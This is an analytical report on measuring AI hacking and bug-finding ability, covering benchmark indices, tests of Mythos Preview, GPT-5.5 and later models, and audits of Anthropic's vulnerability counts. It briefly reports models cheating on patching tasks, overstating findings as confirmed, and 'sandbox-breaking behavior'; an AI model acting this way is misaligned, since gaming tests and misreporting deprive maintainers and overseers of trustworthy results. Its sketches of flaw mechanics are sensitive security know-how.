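There are so many benchmarks that a supporter or a sceptic can usually find one that backs their view. Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI, an index of about fifteen benchmarks, to try to avoid this problem. An index of this kind assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the numbers that best fit all the published scores. Readers can then compare two models that haven't taken exactly the same tests.

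Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a level that the line would have reached about 7 months later (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end for Mythos Preview is a real jump, but its lead over the trend could be anywhere from modest to more than a year.

The index is only partly independent of the developers, because Epoch AI took many of the scores from their own reports. Four benchmarks account for much of Mythos Preview's jump. One is Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100% on it because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. The other three are ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, so the jump doesn't depend only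 on Anthropic's claims.

Epoch AI also had to combine scores that mean different things. Most of the benchmarks measure the share of single attempts that succeed. OpenAI counts a task in its own CTFs as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would score 20% by the first method and 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, by the second. Either method works for comparing two models on the same benchmark, but a reader who doesn't know which one was used can learn little from a score of 93%.

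Some tasks may also be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that an attacker could use only 60 to 70% of its flaws to run code, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Epoch AI found that the index's results barely changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

### How GPT-5.5 came out both equal and inferior

The mix-up over the two versions of Mythos Preview only partly explains why GPT-5.5 looked equal to it in some tests and worse in others.

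| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first version of Mythos Preview tested | 3 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's six longest single tasks | All six, every time | Five of six every time, and all six with a larger token limit |
| ExploitBench (CAISI) | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive (CAISI) | 65.6% | 70.5% |

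The first two rows differ only in the version of Mythos Preview, so a sceptic in May could have quoted AISI's April result accurately and still been wrong about the model Glasswing members were using.

The third row shows a different problem, which is that the tasks were too easy. Benchmarks become saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. To see why this hides differences, take two models, one of which has ten times the other's odds of solving any given task. CAISI would put them 400 points apart on its scale of ability, using a formula familiar from chess ratings:

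probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

On hard tasks, where the weaker model solves 50%, the stronger one solves 91%. On easy tasks, where the weaker model solves 95%, the stronger one solves 99.5%. The difference in ability is the same, but the gap in scores shrinks from 41 points to less than 5. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, such as the widely used Cybench, the smaller gap would be about two tasks, and a couple of badly worded questions could hide it.

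Epoch AI found that about 5% of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym benchmark describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to know which one to target, so even a perfect model could not be sure of scoring above about 95%. The instructions also don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. Epoch AI regards the benchmark as essentially saturated, so the high score that Anthropic cited at launch showed that Mythos Preview was capable, but not how far ahead of other models it was.

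AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. As of February 2026, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above that trend. But AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had to limit the models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate an estimate. It can therefore tell how quickly models reached the top of its test, but not how much further they could go.

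Epoch AI could see a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mainly because two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, included tasks that neither model could reliably complete. When two models are reported as level, it is therefore worth checking first whether both scored near the maximum, since the benchmark may have been too easy to show a difference.

### Models released since April

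Mythos Preview is no longer the best model at these tasks. In July, the UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026) reported that four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones. The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. No model had completed the range before April, but by July completions were becoming routine and the range was close to saturated.

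The most detailed outside test of a more recent model is of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed after concluding, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, the model attacks real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

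It found several previously unknown flaws, including one that let it take over the server process of a widely used database. Another gave it control of part of a common browser, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. Neither model completed any challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

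Irregular sorted FrontierCyber's challenges into categories by predicted difficulty, but the challenges a human expert expects to be hard are evidently not always hard for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is therefore more informative than the result for any one category.

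Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can carry out long attacks from start to finish, allows a rough comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 in figures that Epoch AI collected from Anthropic in June. Irregular may have changed the test between these results, but the gap is wide enough to make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview still leads.

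In a set of shorter challenges run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved every kind of network attack and exploitation task, but it scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion has stalled while everything else improves, tests without defenders, such as AISI's ranges, will increasingly exaggerate what a model could do to a company that is watching its network. Irregular's evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22, so larger tests are needed before relying on this result.

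AISI has started to run such tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports results from three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about equally well on them, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

Independent testers do not appear to have published hacking results for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. For Anthropic's models, readers have to rely mostly on the company, which reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public and restricted versions still differ only in their safeguards, so testing Fable 5.2 does not remove the need to rely on Anthropic.

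Anthropic's main new figure for Mythos 5.2 measures how well it finds flaws, not how well it exploits them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The number of flaws missed was therefore about 44% lower, at 190 instead of 342. Because the flaws were already public, both models may have read about some of them in training, which would raise their scores. The percentages also leave out false alarms, so a model could score 100% by flagging every line of code as dangerous.

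### Testing defence

Success at attacking is easier to score than success at defending. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester only has to check whether the model found the flag. A test of detection has to count both missed attacks and false alarms, and a test of patching has to check that the patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else. This difference probably explains part of the imbalance in Epoch AI's set, where CTI-REALM is the only benchmark about defence.

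CTI-REALM tests whether a model can write detection rules that work on records of activity from computers and cloud services, and scores the model from 0 to 1 on how well the rules do. Security teams write rules like these every day. But the only Mythos Preview score that Epoch AI could find was for the early version, so we can't use the benchmark to judge the model that Anthropic's partners received.

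Dahiya and colleagues tested whether models can tell flawed code from sound code. They showed six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, a series of short functions and asked whether each one was flawed. About half of the functions had a flaw. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flaws, the highest share, but it also flagged 43% of the sound functions.

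These error rates would be a much bigger problem in real software, where most functions are sound. If 100 functions out of 10,000 contained a flaw, Sonnet 4.6 would catch 92 of them and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so only 2% of its warnings would be genuine. The researchers work for a company that trains specialized security models, and the company's own model did best, wrongly flagging 9.7% of the sound functions. In the same example, it would still raise about 960 false alarms, and about 8% of its warnings would be genuine.

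Mythos Preview was not among the models tested. Anthropic has it test its initial findings on the running program, which removes many false alarms. The result is a good reason not to rely on a model's initial assessment of code, but it doesn't show that a model that tests its findings would do as badly.

The same researchers hid 118 flaws in five web applications and had the models look for them without the source code. The general-purpose models found 4 to 8%, or 10 to 19% when they could use a browser and a professional testing tool. When the researchers wrote a testing procedure for each type of flaw and had the models follow it, detection rose above 50% by the researchers' measure. This fits AISLE's argument about the system around the model.

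Results on patching are weaker than those on attack. In June, the day after Claude Fable 5 was released, Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested it on fixing 200 real vulnerabilities. Its code worked in 59.8% of the tasks but passed the security tests in only 19.0%, which put it in the middle of Endor Labs' ranking. It ran out of time and cheated more often than any earlier model, but it also solved four tasks that no model had solved before.

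Some of this may be due to Fable 5's safeguards, so Mythos 5 might well have done better. But a maintainer without special access would have faced the same safeguards. A patch that works but leaves the flaw in place can be worse than no patch, since it gives the maintainer a reason to stop looking.

There is even less evidence on triage, which means deciding which reported flaws matter most. Epoch AI thinks triage is one of Mythos Preview's strengths, along with a low rate of false alarms, but it bases that view on accounts from companies that used the model. Anthropic found that its later model Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If building an exploit is the best way to tell whether a flaw is serious, exploit benchmarks may indirectly measure triage. Someone could test this by having several models rank the flaws in the same set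 of old reports, then comparing the rankings with the flaws that attackers later used.

The British government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because of these gaps. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how the models perform. Live systems involve things that benchmarks leave out, such as old software, incomplete records and staff who may be too busy to read more warnings.

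## Comparing the model with tools defenders already have

Defenders were finding vulnerabilities with fuzzers, human reviewers and cheaper AI models before Mythos Preview existed. Suppose a company spends $50,000 scanning its code with the new model and finds 50 real flaws. If its old tools would have found 40 of them for the same money, the new model added at most 10. It added fewer if the old tools would also have found flaws that the new model missed.

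Few outsiders can run Mythos Preview, so most have tested the alternatives instead. They take a flaw that Anthropic has published, give another model the code containing it, and see whether that model finds the flaw too.

### AISLE's test with small models

Fort published the best-known test of this kind in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of the launch. He gave eight small or cheap models the single faulty function from FreeBSD's file server, told them that its input comes from the network, and asked them to look for security flaws. Each model got one reply and no tools. All eight found the overflow, and the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, correctly calculated that it could reach 304 bytes.

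The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenBSD compares sequence numbers to track which parts of a transmission have arrived. If two numbers are about two billion apart, the comparison overflows, so an attacker can choose a value that passes two checks that should be mutually exclusive. The system then deletes every entry in a list, tries to write to an entry that no longer exists, and crashes. Fort hinted at the overflow by prompting the models to consider how the numbers wrap around. Even so, only one of the eight models recovered the whole chain. Another, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

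Fort could choose the right function and write the right hint only because Anthropic had already published the answer. He acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on how well the models would do if they scanned code on their own. He also hadn't given them tools to build exploits, and he thought Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He argued, correctly, that any good scanning system gives a model small pieces of code. But those include all the pieces that have nothing wrong with them, and the system has no published answer to show which hint belongs to which piece.

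A reader then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this test with six models, running each three times on both the faulty and the corrected code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. The most common mistake was the claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, although FreeBSD stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

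### What false alarms cost

A tool that wrongly flags two-thirds of sound code raises too many false alarms to be useful for scanning a whole program, even if it never misses a flaw. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, the tool would catch all 10 but also flag two-thirds of the other 9,990, producing 6,660 false alarms. One report in 667 would be genuine. If each report took an hour to check, checking them all would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

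A tool that also catches all 10 but wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions would raise about 100 false alarms, and one person could check everything it flags in under three weeks. Both tools would get a perfect score on a test that used only flawed code, as Fort's original test did.

Assuming that a model flags two-thirds of sound functions may be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because corrected functions look more like flawed ones than ordinary code does. But it is not unreasonable for C, the language used for most of FreeBSD. Dahiya and colleagues found that four of six general-purpose models caught at least 95% of the flawed C functions in their test, but at most 58% of each model's warnings were genuine. If half of the C functions were flawed, these four models must have flagged more than two-thirds of the sound ones.

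A comparison on equal budgets has to count the wages of the people who check the reports. Otherwise, a model that costs a few cents to run but produces one good finding among hundreds of bad ones would look like a bargain.

### AISLE's later replies

Fort answered his critics on 14 April with a free scanner called nano-analyzer. *System Over Model* explains that the scanner goes through a program file by file without being told where to look. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. It then looks for flaws, challenges each finding in several rounds of review, and finally accepts or rejects it.

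Fort ran the scanner with six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in only one of 18 runs on the corrected file. For the three models that had also taken the earlier test, the scanner reduced false alarms from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, but it also reduced detections from 9 in 9 to 6 in 9. Fort seems to have counted only false alarms about this flaw, so we can't tell how many other mistaken reports the scanner produced.

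He then ran it on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real, unreported bugs, including one about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing how serious that bug was. These discoveries are better evidence for AISLE's argument than the earlier test, because nobody knew about the bugs in advance.

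The computing for all these experiments cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, an hour's review of each of 40 candidates would cost $4,000. Fort also expected the scanner to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He ran the scanner on OpenBSD but doesn't report that it found the 27-year-old flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar tried it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two free models, and both seemed at first to miss the known flaw.

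In July, AISLE followed this with a larger benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 published flaws. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of the operating systems in Anthropic's showcase examples. The models averaged 3.4 or 4.1 findings per rediscovered flaw, depending on the set-up. The benchmark contains no sound code, so it cannot measure their rate of false alarms.

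The researchers all worked for AISLE or had ties to it, which they disclosed, and they published their data so that others could check it. The bigger problem is that AISLE's own system had found all 95 flaws, so the test cannot show how cheap models would do on flaws that only Mythos Preview can find. The researchers also didn't run any frontier model on the same files for comparison.

By June, Fort was claiming that AISLE matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts the credits in public security advisories. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD, and AISLE led by five to one in OpenSSL's April release. These counts don't show which system is better, because outsiders don't know how much either company spent or how thoroughly it searched. But Anthropic's search added nothing for the one flaw it was credited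 with in that OpenSSL release, because AISLE had reported the flaw 63 days earlier.

### The same flaws with less help

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, repeated the exercise without the hints. Its researchers used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked each model only to find the vulnerability. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, giving each model eight attempts at each task.

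When the models received the whole file, none of the 80 attempts earned full marks. In OpenBSD, only one attempt in 40 named the right function as the main problem. In FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 did so twice in eight attempts. Opus 4.6 reached the right function seven times, but only after proposing a different flaw.

The models did better when they received only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and Qwen each fully identified the OpenBSD flaw once, but Gemini missed it in all eight attempts. In FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained in every attempt how the code's rounding of lengths could defeat a check. Semgrep gave them only partial marks because they didn't describe the full 304-byte overflow.

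Semgrep announced that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but this result depends partly on how strictly it marked partial answers. A FreeBSD maintainer who read one of those answers would probably have looked at the right lines of code. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in its findings, because it reports that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code for them, and it sells such software.

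*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports a more controlled test at University College London. David and Gervais chose six flaws linked to Mythos and gave three models the relevant files, tools for reading the code, and identical instructions and limits. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw, and five of those were GPT-5.5's. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. David and Gervais call one of the models Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give is for the much older Claude Opus 4, so their test may understate what Anthropic's public models could do at the time.

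| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with an explanation of its input | 8 of 8 attempts |
| Semgrep, function only | The function | 0 of 40 fully, but all 16 by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in part |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file | 0 of 40 fully, 2 in part |
| Fort, scanner | The file, an AI-written briefing and several rounds of review | 13 of 18 attempts |
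| David and Gervais | Two files and tools for reading them | 4 of 9 attempts |

AISLE and Semgrep both tested GPT-5.4 on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Inside AISLE's scanner, the model found the flaw in all three attempts. When Semgrep gave it the file and a plain request, its best results were partial answers in two of eight attempts. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the two companies marked the answers differently, but the result still supports Fort's argument that the system around a model matters a great deal.

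None of these researchers could run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so we don't know how often it would have found the OpenBSD flaw in three attempts, or in eight. This matters because Anthropic made far more attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of finding a certain flaw on each attempt would find it about 1.5% of the time with three attempts, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. Someone who compared those two results would mistake a difference in budget for a huge difference in ability. David and Gervais therefore conclude that the public evidence doesn't yet show how much of the result is due to the model's ability rather than the search method and the budget.

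### The May scan of curl

The scan of curl comes closer to a direct test of added value, because it used Mythos itself on code that other tools had already searched. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Probably a dozen or more of these bugs were serious enough to become published vulnerabilities. curl's developers had also been fuzzing the code for years.

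In these 178,000 lines of code, the Mythos scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which it rated low severity. The scan found no memory-safety flaws. It also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, which Stenberg found very well explained, with barely any false positives. He still concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding flaws than earlier tools. He added that this was "just one source code repository" and that the model might do much better elsewhere.

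The tool that runs last is at a disadvantage in this kind of test. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and two equally good tools each find 60% of the flaws that remain when they run. The first finds 60. The second finds 60% of the remaining 40, which is 24, so it looks less than half as good. If both tools tend to overlook the same flaws, the second will find even fewer. Stenberg likewise noted that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find.

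This disadvantage doesn't matter to curl's maintainers, because they wanted to know what Mythos could add to the tools they already had. In May, it added one minor vulnerability and some useful bug reports. Other software developers can learn much less from the result. Hardly any company has checked its internal software as thoroughly as curl has been checked, so Mythos would probably find many more flaws there. But cheaper tools would find many more too, and the curl scan doesn't show how many they would miss.

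Mythos found few vulnerabilities in curl, but more remained. Fort reported in June that curl had 12 more confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be published. Some of the 12 may have been in newer code, and many people and tools were involved in finding them, whereas the May report came from a single scan. Anthropic has since begun scanning curl through a service for open-source projects, which sent its first report on 5 November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

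### What Anthropic's partners report

Organizations with access to Mythos Preview could compare it with their other tools directly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the most detailed account. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the 423 security bugs that it fixed in April:

| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs fixed in April |
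|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, roughly eight times as many as the other AI models. Mozilla doesn't report how much computing time each model had or whether they searched the same files, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview is eight times as good. Mozilla had built its scanning system around Claude Opus 4.6 and had already found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with it. Monthly fixes had risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March, before the jump in April. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better methods of using them.

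Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases the high rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm it. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer. Mozilla has an interest in presenting Firefox as secure, but it published a sample of 12 bug reports months earlier than usual so outsiders could judge their quality.

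Mozilla's logs also show that the AI models repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox using a method that human researchers had used in the past. These attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to block that whole class of attack. Defenders could spend money on such changes instead of on a better bug finder, but none of the comparisons above includes this option.

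The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products and found 75 flaws. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares this with the company's usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) groups the 75 flaws into 26 CVEs, more than five times as many as in a normal month, which has fewer than 5. One CVE can cover several flaws, so if the usual 5 to 10 are also CVEs, Axios' ratio is too high.

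Neither ratio measures what Mythos Preview added on its own. Palo Alto Networks also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and doesn't say which model found what. It compared its first full scan of all its products with an ordinary month, so some of the increase was a backlog that any thorough search might have uncovered. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that it had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building the system around the models. The company also warned that attackers would catch up within three to five months, and recommended its own products and consulting service as protection.

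Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, came closest to a fair comparison. It ran Mythos Preview and other frontier models through the same scanning system on its own code, with Mythos Preview covering more than 50 repositories. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". They usually stopped before working out whether an attacker could use a bug, whereas Mythos Preview combined minor bugs into working attacks. Mythos Preview's reports were also clearer and took less effort to check. Cloudflare gives no counts and argues that the models are too different for a clean comparison. It also sells a kind of protection that companies have more reason to buy if bugs are dangerous even before anyone can patch them.

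Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the least detail. Its *Building AI defenses at scale* describes the model as "more productive than previous models at surfacing security findings" and says it needed less guidance from engineers. AWS used the model on code that other AI systems were already reviewing continuously. A count of new findings would therefore have been a hard test of added value, like the curl scan, but AWS did not publish one. AWS is Anthropic's main cloud provider and offered Mythos Preview to selected customers, so it stood to gain from a favourable account.

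### More skill or more spending

Epoch AI combined the public records of 21 organizations and found that they disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April, and 262% more in May, than their 2025 level. The timing is consistent with Mythos Preview's release, but also with the sudden arrival of up to $100 million in credits and strong interest from executives who had just read about the model.

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. An organization could have found that many with its old tools by spending 3.6 times as much, if each extra dollar was as effective as the first. In practice it would need to spend even more, because people find the easy flaws first. The partners may well have spent that much, and without their spending figures nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a bigger search. Epoch AI therefore considers the size of the improvement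 in finding flaws unclear.

Cloudflare's experience supports Epoch AI's view that the model helps defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the security company XBOW was less sure. After testing the model, XBOW called it "extremely powerful for source code audits" but found that it sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice. In curl, three of the five vulnerabilities that the model labeled as confirmed were false positives. Fewer false alarms would help even if the model found no additional flaws, because maintainers could check more reports in the same time. But nobody has published how many hours reviewers saved.

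### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which several models search the same code on the same budget and reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Such an experiment would settle how the model compares with the tools defenders already have. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the same set of known flaws, but its comparison left out false alarms and the effort of checking them.

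The experiment would start with perhaps 20 programs, some heavily checked and others ordinary, each fixed at one version. The researchers would choose code with no published flaws in that version, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They would also mix in functions with known corrections, to measure false alarms. Every model would get the same budget, say $20,000 per program, for computing and human review combined. A cheaper model could search many more times, so an expensive one would have to find more per attempt to match it.

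Each model should run twice, once inside the same scanning system as the others and once inside whatever system suits it best. The first run would isolate the model's own ability, and the second would show a buyer what each complete product can do, which is the comparison AISLE cares about. David and Gervais add that researchers should publish their stopping rules in advance, because a search that ends as soon as it succeeds looks cheaper than it was.

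The comparison should include a mixture of cheap models. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of the 95 flaws in their study for $66 by splitting 12 passes among three inexpensive models, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. Semgrep and Klarich also noticed that different models find different flaws. Comparing Mythos Preview only with the next best single model could therefore exaggerate its advantage.

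Once the models have finished, reviewers would remove duplicates and judge every report without knowing where it came from. The main result would be how many serious flaws only Mythos Preview found and how many only the other tools found. If those counts were 20 and 15, a defender would gain little by replacing the other tools with Mythos Preview, but would have a good reason to use both if they could afford to.

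Mozilla could run a smaller version on its own. It says changing the model in its scanning system is "trivial", and it has already confirmed and fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. If Anthropic still makes both models available, Mozilla could give Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview equal budgets to search the version of Firefox from just before those fixes. Both models predate most of the fixes, so neither could have learned about those flaws in training.

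## Auditing the count of flaws found and fixed

Until someone runs such an experiment, most arguments about AI bug-hunting will rely on counts. Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed count, a dashboard of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. Readers can use simple arithmetic to check how well the figures support the claims that Anthropic and its critics base on them.

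### The same patches as 12.4% or 1.7%

Anthropic launched the dashboard on 22 May, and Anthropic last updated it on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Part of that total sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
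| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched 629 flaws, which was 12.4% of the reports they had received but only 1.7% of the candidates. The higher figure is the share of reports that had led to a patch, while the lower one is the share of the models' output that had. It would be unfair to blame maintainers for the lower figure, since Anthropic had not reported 87% of the candidates to them.

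A fix rate should also count only patches for the flaws in the total. Dividing the 629 patches by the 6,009 flaws that outside firms judged valid gives 10.5%, but that isn't the share of those flaws that were patched. Anthropic sent most of its reports straight to maintainers without showing them to the firms, and an unknown number of the patches fix flaws from those reports.

The share of reports that led to a patch rose from 6.1% in May to about 18% in early September, then fell to 12.4% in November. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches in early September, when maintainers had received about 2,300 reports. Maintainers had patched another 208 flaws by November, but the share fell because Anthropic had more than doubled the number of reports.

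An auditor can avoid this problem by tracking each month's reports separately. The May and November totals already set a rough upper limit on the share of early reports that led to a patch. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports that maintainers had by 22 May, only 39% of those reports had led to a patch more than five months later. The limit would be somewhat higher if Anthropic has since removed some of the 1,596 as duplicates, but a large share of the early reports would still have passed the usual 90 days without a known fix.

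Anthropic gave a more encouraging figure in May, when it said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. The average couldn't include the other 455, however old they were, because they hadn't been patched yet.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if the fix arrived after its report, but the report didn't necessarily prompt the fix. Another researcher may have reported the same flaw, or the maintainer may have found it independently. SRLabs, a security research company, criticized an earlier Anthropic total of more than 500 validated flaws because validating a flaw is far from getting a fix into use. The count of 629 patches is closer to a measure of fixes in use, but it doesn't show whether users have installed them.

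### What the 94.2% true positive rate covers

Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% comes from 6,009 true positives among the 6,376 candidates that outside firms have reviewed. Those are 17% of all candidates, so the rate doesn't directly measure the other 31,590. If half of those are real, the rate for all candidates is 57%. If they are real as often as the reviewed ones, it is still 94.2%.

Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the firms didn't review a random sample. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated about 92% of the reviewed candidates high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. The true positive rate is therefore a reasonable guide to serious-looking candidates but a weak one to the rest. The rate for the rest could be higher or lower, because the model may test its most alarming findings more carefully or may exaggerate them more.

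"True positive" also covers more than most readers would expect. Anthropic includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. It does so because the firms judge a finding before the maintainer sees it, so nobody knows what the maintainer will decide. Anthropic also warns that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

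A smaller check shows how the definition of a true positive can change the rate. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers reviewed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of a new Anthropic scanner. They judged 85 suitable for a normal report to the maintainer. Another 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was wrong. By the dashboard's definition, the true positive rate would be 99%, but only 88% of the findings would have been new to a maintainer.

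The dashboard's rate has risen from 90.8% in May. Subtracting the May figures from the November ones shows that firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 candidates they reviewed in between, or 95.7%. The totals don't show whether the rise came from better models, better automatic filtering or a different mix of software.

### The "thousands" of April

Anthropic wrote on 7 April that it had "identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". By then, according to Carlini and colleagues, people had reviewed 198 of Claude's reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The figure of "thousands" therefore depended on Claude's own ratings and on the assumption that the remaining reports were as accurate as those 198.

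Outsiders could confirm very little of this. About a week after the launch, VulnCheck searched the public records and found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Of these, 28 were Firefox flaws published before Glasswing began, and only one was explicitly linked to Glasswing. The number was likely to be small so early, because nearly all of the flaws were still unpatched.

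By 22 May, people had assessed 1,752 candidate flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, to be as serious as claimed. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates with such ratings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove real and serious. So six weeks after Anthropic announced "thousands", people had confirmed about 1,100 serious flaws in open-source software.

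The claim has probably become true since then. If the share of valid flaws that are serious is the same now as in May, roughly 4,000 of the 6,009 flaws that firms have confirmed are of high or critical severity, though some will be repeats. In April, a careful reader could have accepted that the model had flagged thousands of serious flaws, but not that people had confirmed them.

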